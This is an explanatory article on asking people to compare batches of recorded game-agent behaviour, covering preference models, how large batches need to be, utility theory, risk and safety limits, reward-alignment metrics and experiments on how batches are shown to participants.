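# Asking people which batch of AI agent behaviour they prefer: studies in game environments

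## What a batch comparison is and how a study is put together

A batch comparison asks a person which of two sets of recorded behaviour they prefer, each produced by a different computer program. Researchers who build game-playing programs can use these comparisons to find out which program people prefer. They compare sets because the programs rarely play the same way twice, so a single recording can mislead.

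The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error. An *agent* is a program that chooses actions in a game. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, or *state*, and the rule may involve chance. One play of the game from start to finish is an *episode*, and a *trajectory* is the record of states and actions in an episode or in part of one. A *reward function* gives a number to each step of play. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write for a trajectory $\tau$ of $H$ steps as

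$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(s_h,a_h).$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one when $\gamma=0.9$, and just as much when $\gamma=1$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes the policy could produce. A *batch* is a set of trajectories that the same policy produced under the same conditions.

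In an invented delivery game, an agent drives a van around a town and earns one point of reward per parcel delivered, with no discounting. Two agents play 100 episodes each. Agent A delivers 9 parcels in 80 episodes and crashes in the other 20 before delivering any. Agent B delivers 8 parcels in every episode. Someone who watches one episode of each will most likely see A beat B by 9 to 8, without learning that A crashes in one episode out of five.

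### From short clips to batches

People began to compare agents' behaviour because good reward functions are hard to write. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the approach to two independent 2011 papers, by Akrour and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, which proposed inferring an agent's objective from judgements that one behaviour is better than another. Most later work cites the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. A program fitted a reward function to their answers while an agent trained on that function. With 700 answers per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as they did when trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each. In Qbert, the agent never learned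 to clear the first level from human answers, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

To get from answers to a reward function, Christiano and colleagues needed a preference model, an assumed formula for how likely a person is to choose one option over another. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(\tau_2)-R(\tau_1)\big)}.$$

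The left side is the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2, and it depends only on the difference between their returns. If a good episode of A has return 9 and an episode of B has return 8, the probability of choosing A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. Equal returns give 50%, and a gap of five parcels gives over 99%. Doubling the reward to two points per parcel doubles the difference, which raises the 73% to 88%. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is very large. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

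The comparisons described so far set one trajectory or clip against another. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, formally define the batch version, in which a person sees two sets of trajectories and gives a one-bit answer about which has the higher average reward. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the averages replace the individual returns. A averages 7.2 parcels and B averages 8.0, so the model predicts that 69% of people choose B, although A wins 80 of every 100 single pairs drawn at random. Zhang and colleagues make the simpler assumption that a person always picks the higher average, and they expect batches of moderate size to be about as easy to judge as single trajectories. Both are assumptions of a mathematical analysis. The first is strong, because a participant who hates crashes may choose B without averaging anything.

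Some related designs have confusingly similar names. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses the term *batch active learning* for a method in which the batch is a set of questions, each showing one pair of trajectories. The algorithm prepares several questions at once (ten in the experiments) because the person would otherwise have to wait while it computed the most informative next question. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) comes closer to a batch comparison, since its method samples $k$ trajectories from each of two policies, but it then asks about all $k^2$ pairs. With $k=10$, that makes 100 single-pair questions, whereas a batch comparison needs only one. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) does use a batch comparison, which it calls group trajectory comparison. People see two groups of trajectories,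 each group produced by one setting of the reward function.

### Training new agents and judging finished ones

Christiano and colleagues used people's answers to train agents. The program fits a reward function to the answers, and the agent then pursues that reward function in situations nobody has judged. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the reward function is fitted to predict comparisons but is then used to steer an agent, and that this mismatch can make the resulting policy worse than it need be. The timing of the comparisons also matters. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training (with a simulated judge), their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

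Judging finished agents is simpler because their policies don't change while people are judging them. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,049 comparisons by 65 online workers, who watched pairs of videos of 17 players attempting tasks in Minecraft. Two of the players were human experts. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 612 similar comparisons of seven policies for robot arms, made at seven universities. Neither study ran batch comparisons, because each question showed only one attempt per player or policy, but their methods cover most of the procedure that a batch study needs.

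*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) falls between the two uses. Participants corrected an agent in a small grid game, and the system switched to whichever ready-made policy best matched the corrections. Participants then decided whether to keep the new policy or go back to the old one.

### The steps of a study

A researcher who wants to judge finished agents by their batches first has to fix the start conditions. Games draw their chance events from a random seed, a number that determines the whole sequence, so two agents that play the same seed can face the same town and the same traffic. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a typical current set-up: 100 episodes per policy, the same 100 seeds for every policy, and a comparison episode by episode. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the statistical reason. If $Y_1$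 and $Y_0$ are the two policies' outcomes on a seed and $n$ is the number of seeds, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{paired difference})=\mathrm{Var}(\text{unpaired difference})-\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0).$$

In Sharma's simulated economy, the outcomes of two policies on the same seed correlated at 0.68 to 0.99. The 95% interval for one policy's effect on wealth inequality ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without, so only the paired analysis showed a clear effect. The seeds controlled the policies' training as well as their play, so outcomes may correlate less for agents that are already trained. Pairing also gives no gain when outcomes are uncorrelated. In the delivery game, it would not make the estimated difference in means more precise, because B scores 8 on every seed.

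Participants probably also find two batches easier to judge when both begin from the same state, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Atreya and colleagues required their evaluators to match the scene closely within each pair. The clips in the 2017 experiments generally began from different states.

The next step is to run the episodes, and their number matters more than it may seem. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), one unchanged agent replayed the same twenty puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Its score within a game typically varied with a standard deviation of almost 19 points, on a scale that measures an agent's efficiency against a human's. Yet single runs are common. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared 16 agent configurations on 25 games from the same benchmark with one run per game. According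 to *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), robotics researchers usually report an average over 20 to 30 trials, and a few lucky successes can reverse the ranking of two policies that perform similarly. In the delivery game, if A's true crash rate is 20%, A has about a 10% chance of finishing with a higher mean than B in a sample of 25 episodes.

With the episodes in hand, the researcher computes metrics, numbers that summarise a trajectory or a batch. For the two delivery agents, three ordinary metrics give this picture:

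| Metric over 100 episodes | Agent A | Agent B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean parcels delivered | 7.2 | 8.0 | B |
| Median parcels delivered | 9 | 8 | A |
| Crash rate | 20% | 0% | B |

Every figure in the table is correct, but the choice of summary determines which batch a participant prefers. A participant who sees only the medians will reasonably choose A, and one who sees only the means or the crash rates will reasonably choose B. More sophisticated statistics do not remove the problem. The interquartile mean, which many reinforcement learning researchers recommend, averages only the middle half of the results. For A it is 9, because all 20 crashes fall in one of the two quarters it discards.

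This happens with real agents too. In *SUN* (2026), a paper on agents that explore mazes and other environments, one version of the method ranks second by interquartile mean and fifth by median. It collapses on some runs of the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean excludes those runs. The median reflects these failures, though it doesn't reflect the ones in the delivery game. It is safer to add a measure of the worst cases, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises for tasks where safety matters. In the delivery game, the worst tenth of A's episodes average 0 parcels, and the worst tenth of B's average 8.

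A study can also go wrong when different parts of it compute the same metric in different ways. Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2026), in *Metric Aggregation Divergence*, rebuilt the structure of a published program for choosing epidemic policies and found that in 64.2% of 500 runs its first and last stages selected different policies as best. In their test, replacing the mean over an episode with the median made no significant difference, but replacing it with the value at the final step did. Running more episodes did not fix the problem. Their remedy is to compute each metric with a single shared function. In a batch study, the same code should therefore produce the number shown to participants and the number used in the analysis.

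Few people would watch 200 episodes to answer one question, so participants see a *summary outcome* (metrics, selected clips or a text) instead of the whole batch. What they see can therefore differ from what the study measures. Solomon and colleagues counted a policy as better if it scored higher on average over 18 starting boards, but participants saw at most one side-by-side demonstration before each choice, so they could judge it perfectly and still choose the worse policy. Researchers also have to decide what to hide from participants. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the Atari screen so that the true reward could not influence the comparison, and Atreya and colleagues did not tell evaluators which policies they were running.

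Participants who do not know the game need some preparation before they can answer the question. Solomon and colleagues gave them a tutorial, a comprehension quiz and three practice episodes, and the Atari contractors were told to play each game for five minutes first. Studies also differ in what they ask. The Atari contractors were asked to pick the clip in which "better things happen", and could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". Milani and colleagues asked which player was better overall and allowed a draw. Atreya and colleagues asked for a preference and left the grounds to the evaluator, who also scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100. A batch study has to make a similar choice. "Which batch has the higher average?" has a right answer that the researcher can check. A researcher who wants to know whether people mind the crashes would instead ask "Which do you prefer?", which has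 no right answer.

After people choose, they give a reason, or *rationale*. Milani and colleagues asked for a written justification of every choice and received about 114,000 words, or about 37 per comparison. They also asked the workers several narrower questions, such as which player seemed more human-like. Atreya and colleagues collected free-text explanations and had a language model condense them into a report on each policy's strengths and weaknesses. The report cited particular recordings so that readers could check its claims.

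A study of only two agents can report the share of people who chose each. Studies of many agents usually fit a ranking, often with another form of the Bradley-Terry model. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) gives each policy $i$ a positive ability score $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that people prefer $i$ to $j$ at $\theta_i/(\theta_i+\theta_j)$, so people are predicted to prefer a policy with score 3 to one with score 1 in 75% of comparisons. Studies also need a rule for ties. *RobotArena ∞* leaves ties out of the fit, while Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side and dropped only the "can't tell" answers. If 30 people choose A, 20 choose B and 50 call it a tie, A's share is 60% under the first rule and 55% under the second.

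The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions. Atreya and colleagues let evaluators pick their own tasks, which broke this assumption, so they added terms for how hard each task is and how well each policy suits it. Badithela and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry rankings from small samples look definite but can have high error rates. They instead test pairs of policies on measured performance, give more of the trials to policies that are hard to tell apart, and keep the chance of any wrong ordering below a preset limit.

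A batch study has sampling uncertainty from both its participants and its episodes. Recruiting more participants reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the participants. If a thousand people all see the same 25 episodes, and A happened to crash only twice in those episodes, their answers will agree closely about an unrepresentative batch.

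## Formal results on what comparing batches can reveal

A small batch can favour the worse of two agents by chance. Zhang and colleagues worked out how large a batch must be before the agent with the higher average usually wins. Their analysis assumes that people can average many episodes accurately and that the average is what they care about. Decision theorists have debated the second assumption since the 1940s, and their results show which preferences a batch comparison can capture.

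### How many episodes a batch needs

Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which single-pair comparisons favour the wrong option. Action 1 pays a large amount $D$ with probability $1/D$ and pays $1-\varepsilon$ otherwise, where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. Action 2 always pays 1. With $D=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, action 1 pays 10 a tenth of the time and 0.9 the rest of the time, so its average is

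$$0.1\times 10+0.9\times 0.9=1.81.$$

Action 1 is worth almost twice as much as action 2, but it wins a single-pair comparison only when it gives its large reward, which happens 10% of the time. Asking more people doesn't help, because if a thousand people each see a fresh pair, about 900 will choose action 2.

Larger batches help. In any batch of up to 90 episodes, one jackpot lifts the average of action 1 above 1, so action 1 wins with probability $1-0.9^M$, where $M$ is the number of episodes in each batch. This probability is 47% for batches of six and 52% for batches of seven.

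The delivery game has the opposite pattern. Agent A usually does slightly better than agent B but occasionally crashes and does much worse. Its batch has the higher average only if it crashes in fewer than one episode in nine. The table shows how the results of both examples change with batch size when the judge always picks the batch with the higher average.

| Episodes per batch | Jackpot example: better action wins | Delivery game: worse agent (A) wins |
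|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% |
| 7 | 52% | 21% |
| 9 | 61% | 13% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 21% |
| 50 | 99% | 5% |

The delivery column falls unevenly. In a batch of nine, a single crash brings A's mean down to exactly 8, which ties with B and happens another 30% of the time. In a batch of ten, A can crash once and still average 8.1, so going from nine episodes to ten nearly triples A's chance of winning. A researcher who has already run 100 episodes per agent can look for such jumps by drawing many random batches of the planned size and counting how often their averages put the agents in the same order as the averages over all 100.

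Zhang and colleagues also prove a general result. Voting theorists use the term *Condorcet winner* for an option that beats every rival in more than half of comparisons. The action with the highest average is sure to be the Condorcet winner once the batch size exceeds some constant times $D^2/\Delta^2$, where $D$ is now the largest possible return and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best action's average and another's. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the batch size that guarantees the right answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, supplies a constant. The two batch averages come out in the wrong order with probability at most

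$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{M\Delta^2}{D^2}\right),$$

which drops below one half when $M$ exceeds about $0.69\,D^2/\Delta^2$. For the jackpot example that means 106 episodes, and for the delivery game 88. The exact calculations give 7 and 4. The bound is so much larger because it has to hold for every distribution of returns with the same range and gap. It is a good guide to how batch size should grow as agents get closer, but a poor way to choose the number.

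With three or more agents, single-pair comparisons may produce no Condorcet winner. Suppose agent X delivers 2, 4 or 9 parcels with equal probability, agent Y delivers 1, 6 or 8, and agent Z delivers 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5 parcels, but X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each in five of the nine possible pairings. A Bradley-Terry ranking cannot represent this cycle, because it gives each agent one score.

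Larger batches also cost more episodes. In Zhang and colleagues' learning algorithm, the number of answers needed to settle a comparison grows as the win rate approaches 50%, and the total number of episodes is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{M}{(p_M-\tfrac12)^2},$$

where $p_M$ is the better action's win rate with batches of $M$. In the jackpot example this quantity is smallest at batches of about 23. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they simulated a version of the problem with $D=10$. With batches of 2 and 4 the algorithm settled on a worse policy. Larger batches led it to the best one, and the number of episodes it needed first fell and then rose with batch size. Their calculation counts episodes, which cost little in most games. People's answers usually cost far more, so a study with human participants should lean towards larger batches, as long as people can still take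 them in.

### How people turn a difference into an answer

All of these win rates assume a judge who picks the higher average every time, however small the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, also called the logistic model, the answer is less certain when the two averages are close. (Zhang and colleagues print its batch version with the two averages swapped, which would make people favour the worse batch.)

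The logistic model changes the result of the jackpot example. A judge who compares 0.9 with 1 now picks action 1 in 48% of cases, and a judge who sees action 1 pay 10 picks it almost every time. Action 1 therefore wins 53% of single-pair comparisons, so even batches of one favour the better action. This result depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards are ten times larger, the judge can more easily tell 9 from 10, and action 1 wins only 34% of comparisons.

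Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, study this dependence in general. They use the term *link function* for the rule that converts a difference in average return into a probability of choosing, and they design a learning algorithm that does not require it to be known. One of their examples compares a policy that always earns 1 with a policy that earns 2 with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise gambles, earning 5 a fifth of the time and nothing the rest of the time. The gambling policy averages $1+\varepsilon$, so it is the better one. If judges see one episode of each and always pick the higher return, the gambling policy wins with probability $0.2+0.8\varepsilon$, which exceeds one half only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.375. With a logistic link function, the threshold is 0.277. With a linear link function, the better policy wins a majority however small its advantage.

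Very decisive judges can therefore be worse at this task than judges who waver, because a decisive answer doesn't show how large the difference was. The same problem affects studies that show the same pair to a panel and record only the majority verdict. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ and logistic judges, about 51% of individual answers favour the better policy. But a large panel will almost always agree on which of two episodes is better, and the better policy wins only 44% of the panel verdicts. A study that reports the share of individual answers avoids this particular problem.

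Zhang and Ying define a *limit of distinguishability*, the smallest gap in true average return above which comparisons reliably point to the better policy. Write $V_1$ and $V_0$ for the true averages of the better and worse policy, $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ for the averages in two batches, and $\sigma$ for the link function. For every pair of policies whose gap is at least the limit,

$$\mathbb E\big[\sigma(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)\big]-\tfrac12\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big[\sigma\Big(\frac{V_1-V_0}{2}\Big)-\tfrac12\Big].$$

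The left side measures how far answers lean towards the better policy, averaged over all the batches the two policies might produce. The right side is half the lean that people would show towards a known gap of half the size. Zhang and Ying prove that the limit shrinks at least as fast as $D/\sqrt M$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so, as in the earlier result, batches four times as large can resolve differences about half as big. Their explicit bound is even more conservative than Hoeffding's inequality. For the delivery game with logistic judges, it requires about 20,000 episodes per batch to guarantee that people can detect the gap of 0.8 parcels.

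Their experiments suggest that the direction of a preference is safer to use than its inferred size. ZPG, an earlier algorithm, assumes a logistic formula to infer how much better one trajectory is than another, whereas Sign-SZPO uses only which one the judge prefers. On a simulated running robot, ZPG reached a return of about 1,734 when the judges' choices followed that formula and 1,346 when they followed a linear one. Sign-SZPO reached 1,589 and 1,542 respectively. The judges were programs, and each comparison showed one trajectory per policy, so the experiments did not test how people judge batches.

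Zhang and Ying concede that people may not accurately add up the returns of a large batch, so they recommend smaller ones. Suppose a participant watches 20 episodes of each delivery agent but bases the answer on the five they remember. If those five are a random selection, they will prefer the worse agent 33% of the time instead of 21%, the same rate as with a batch of five. If crashes are more memorable than deliveries, the answer will be biased as well as noisy. Showing the mean as a number spares participants the arithmetic but steers them towards judging by the mean.

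### When a preference comes down to an average

When a policy or a game involves chance, each possible trajectory has some probability of occurring. To prefer one policy to another is then to prefer one probability distribution over trajectories to another, and a batch is a sample from such a distribution. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences of this kind and work out exactly when they amount to wanting the highest expected return. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty:

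- *Completeness*: given any two distributions, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which one the person prefers.
- *Continuity*: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

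Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome such that the person always prefers the distribution with the higher average utility. Here each outcome is a whole trajectory, and its utility need not be the number of parcels or any other metric the researcher chose. For example, someone who counts an episode as a success if the van delivers at least eight parcels, and as a failure otherwise, meets all four conditions and scores A at 80% and B at 100%.

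The utility function gives a number to a complete episode, but reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for each step, and deriving those rewards requires a fifth condition. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already proposed a simple version called memoryless preference: adding the same opening step to two options never changes which one the person prefers. The person with the eight-parcel target breaks this rule. With seven parcels delivered, they prefer one more for certain to a coin flip between none and three, but with five delivered they prefer the coin flip, because one more parcel would still miss the target.

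Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition is slightly stronger, since it also stops later steps from counting for more than earlier ones. They prove that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if its utility function has the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t$ is the opening step, $h$ is everything that follows, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the rest. Applying the formula over and over gives the familiar sum of discounted rewards. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, has a version of this theorem.

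Batch comparisons do not require the fifth condition. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the reward of a trajectory can be any function of the whole trajectory, so the model can represent the person with the eight-parcel target. It requires only the four older conditions and a person who can apply their own scoring to every episode and average the results. To train an agent on a step-by-step reward, a researcher also needs the fifth condition, or has to give the reward function more information, such as a running count of parcels.

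### Risk, safety limits and what a batch leaves out

Many people would give up some average return for a more reliable agent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of preferring a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often describe this preference with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root. Under the square root, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an average utility of 1.66.

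This preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, because the person still maximises average utility, though not average return. But Skalse and Abate prove that when utility is a curved function of return, no step-by-step reward function can rank all policies as the person does. A reward function that only has to make one chosen policy the best is much easier to find, and they show that one always exists if the policy is a fixed rule without randomness. The full ranking matters for a study that compares finished agents, since few of those agents will be the best possible.

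Risk aversion also makes answers ambiguous. If agent A crashed in only 10% of episodes, it would average 8.1 parcels, more than B. But a person with square-root utility would choose B, because its expected utility would be 2.83, compared with 2.70 for A. A researcher who assumed that people pick the higher average return would record this choice as a mistake. Asking the same participants which batch has the higher average, as well as which they prefer, would help to distinguish risk aversion from arithmetic error, because someone who correctly names A and still prefers B has not made such an error.

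Some common preferences break the independence condition, and then no utility function fits them. The best-known evidence comes from choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, which Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe. People first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise in either case. Most take the chance at $5 million. Writing $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the two choices require

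$$0.11\,u_1>0.10\,u_5+0.01\,u_0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.10\,u_5+0.01\,u_0>0.11\,u_1,$$

which cannot both be true.

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this and other work on risk that real people rarely act as expected-utility maximisers. They also give three bets that almost nobody would treat as equally good, although each has an expected value of 4.5: a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1, a coin flip that wins or loses about a million, and a lottery that almost always loses 1 but has a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million.

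Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that people's goals are distinct from their behaviour in pursuing them. Someone who makes the Allais choices might revise one of them after seeing the algebra. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a researcher much, because the participants' unrevised answers are the data. The Allais evidence also concerns very large sums of money, described in words. It gives good reason to doubt that people judge batches by their average, but it doesn't show how often they depart from the average when they judge game agents.

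Bowling and colleagues show that a hard safety limit can also break independence, using the goal of maximising one reward while keeping the average of another above a threshold. In the delivery game, a person might accept any agent with a crash rate of up to 5% and want as many parcels as possible within that limit. They would reject an agent that averages 9 parcels but crashes in 8% of episodes in favour of a crash-free agent that averages 7. Doubling the size of each batch by adding crash-free episodes that average 7 parcels reverses this preference, because the first agent's batch then averages 8 parcels with a 4% crash rate.

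Studies often pool episodes from different conditions, such as light and heavy traffic. If participants think in terms of limits, their preference between two pooled batches can differ from their preference under every separate condition. Researchers who plan to pool episodes should therefore ask about at least some of the conditions separately.

In a related result, Skalse and Abate prove that when a preference depends on several average rewards, a single reward function can reproduce it only if the preference is equivalent to ranking agents by a weighted sum of those rewards. A single reward function usually cannot reproduce a preference that puts fewest crashes first and uses parcels only to break ties, or one that judges each agent by its worst score on any of the rewards.

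A batch also contains no direct evidence about what an agent would do in situations that never came up. If two delivery agents drive identically on clear roads but only one would brake for a pedestrian, their batches will look the same until a pedestrian appears. In Bowling and colleagues' framework, the two policies are equally good in a game without pedestrians because they produce the same distribution of trajectories. Skalse and Abate discuss goals about what an agent could have done, such as always being *able* to return to the start. If a van never tries to return, its batch contains no record of whether it could. To learn about preferences like these, a researcher has to choose start conditions that produce the missing situations, or tell participants about the agent in some other way.

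### Checking a reward function against people's preferences

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a way to measure how well a given reward function matches a person's preferences. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* starts from pairs of trajectories, or of distributions over trajectories, that a person has compared. It orders the same pairs by expected return and measures the agreement with Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings:

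$$\sigma_{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

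Their worked example is about a self-driving car. A successful drive has return 10, staying parked has return 0 and a crash has return −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$, so it ranks above staying parked under the reward function. A person would probably rather leave the car parked. The four options (success, the 90/10 policy, parked, crash) make six pairs, and the person's ranking differs from the reward function's on one of them, which gives a coefficient of $(5-1)/6=0.67$. If the person were indifferent between parking and the 90/10 policy, the coefficient would be $5/\sqrt{5\times6}=0.91$.

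Preferring the parked car does not break any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The reward function may penalise a crash too lightly. With a return of −100 for a crash, the mixture averages −1 and all six pairs agree. Comparing single trajectories could not have exposed the error, because success ranks above parking and parking above a crash whether a crash returns −50 or −500. A strong argument for asking about batches is that comparing the mixture with parking shows how bad the person thinks a crash is. Someone who is indifferent between parking and driving at a crash rate of $p$ values a crash at $-10(1-p)/p$, which is −90 at a crash rate of 10% and −990 at 1%.

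How much a researcher learns depends on which batches they compare. Suppose a person's reward in the delivery game is the number of parcels minus a penalty $w$ for each crash. Choosing B over the original A reveals nothing about the penalty, because B has the higher average reward even when $w$ is zero. If A crashed in only 10% of episodes, choosing B would mean that $8>8.1-0.1w$, so the penalty for a crash would be more than one parcel, in addition to the deliveries the crash prevents. The same choice also fits the person with square-root utility, who has no special dislike of crashes. Adding some episodes in which the van delivers nothing because it is stuck in traffic would help distinguish the two people.

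Muslimani and colleagues also prove that the batches in a comparison should share the same start conditions. Engineers often speed up training by adding hints to the reward, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal. *Potential-based shaping* is a way to do this without changing which policy is best. It gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over a trajectory that never ends, almost everything cancels, and the new return is

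$$G'(\tau)=G(\tau)-\Phi(s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. (For an episode that ends, the same holds if the final state has potential zero.) If both batches have the same distribution of starting states, both averages shift by the same amount and the order stays the same. Otherwise the order can flip. Suppose one batch starts at the depot and averages 10, and the other starts in a suburb and averages 8. If the depot has a potential of 5 and the suburb a potential of 0, the averages become 5 and 8. Two reward functions that are equivalent for training would then get different coefficients from the same human answers. The proof requires only the same mix of starting states, so the batches need not match episode by episode.

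To test whether the coefficient is useful, Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning. Participants chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid game in which an agent must find food and water, and could look at an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. A choice counted as a success if the chosen function trained better agents than the rejected one. The success rate was 0.65 when participants saw only the reward functions, 0.93 when they also saw each function's coefficient, and 0.95 when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. Participants also rated the work as less demanding with the coefficient, at 1.96 on a 7-point scale compared with 3.19 without it.

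Muslimani and colleagues produced the "expert" ranking of the 12 trajectories with a formula that counted the steps on which the agent was not hungry. They used the same metric to decide which reward functions trained better agents, so functions that agreed with the ranking had an advantage. The study supports the claim that a single agreement score helps specialists use a ranking that is already correct. It did not test whether people can produce such a ranking, and the researchers ranked individual trajectories instead of batches.

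*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used human judgements. One of the team watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, and chose the better clip in each pair. Eleven specialists then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match those choices. Agents trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time when the specialists had seen the coefficient, and 20% when they had not. The difference was statistically significant ($p=0.042$), but the groups had only six and five people, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

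The same paper introduces Soft-TAC, which fits a reward function by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. On the Lunar Lander judgements, Soft-TAC produced a landing rate of 70%, compared with 50% for the usual method based on the Bradley-Terry model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Soft-TAC did clearly better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, with average best laps of 271 seconds against 278. The preferences used there came from a rule that the shorter lap time wins, so they are little evidence about human judgement.

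*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested the coefficient as a filter for discarding bad reward functions before training. In samples drawn from a set of 400 preferences, the coefficient predicted which reward functions would produce preferred agents only when the sample was large enough. The main experiments had collected 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few for the filter to help.

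*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) also gives a method for choosing the questions. The method, designed for people who are not specialists, writes the reward as a weighted sum of measurable outcomes. It keeps the range of weights that fits a person's answers about trajectories and chooses further questions to narrow that range. If the questions compared batches instead, each answer would still constrain the weights, as with the crash penalty in the delivery game, but the method would work only for people whose preferences a weighted sum can represent.

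## Experiments on how a batch is shown: groups of clips, selected clips and text

The formal results assume that a participant takes in every episode of both batches, but in practice people see only a summary. Researchers have tried showing small groups of clips, clips selected by an algorithm, and written descriptions. Most of these experiments tested whether people could pick out the better agent or train a good one, so the results are better evidence of what people learn from a display than of which agent they would prefer.

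### Small groups against single pairs

*Promptable Behaviors* comes closest to testing batch comparisons. In it, a simulated robot searches houses for an object, and five weights set the relative value of saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and avoiding collisions. Changing the weights immediately changes the robot's behaviour, without retraining, so each setting acts as a separate policy. The researchers gave people five scenarios, such as a user who is late for a meeting or a house where a child is asleep, and used their answers to infer suitable weights for each scenario.

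Three conditions showed 100 trajectories each:

| Format | Answers given | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 50 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Groups of two | 25 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 0.862 | 0.588 |

The similarity score compares the inferred weights with weights that human experts chose, and equals 1 when the proportions match exactly. The win rate comes from a separate test, in which people read a scenario and chose between a trajectory made for it and one made for a different scenario, so guessing would give 0.5. With five scenarios, there are only 20 such match-ups per method, so the rise from 0.552 to 0.650 means about two more correct choices in 20.

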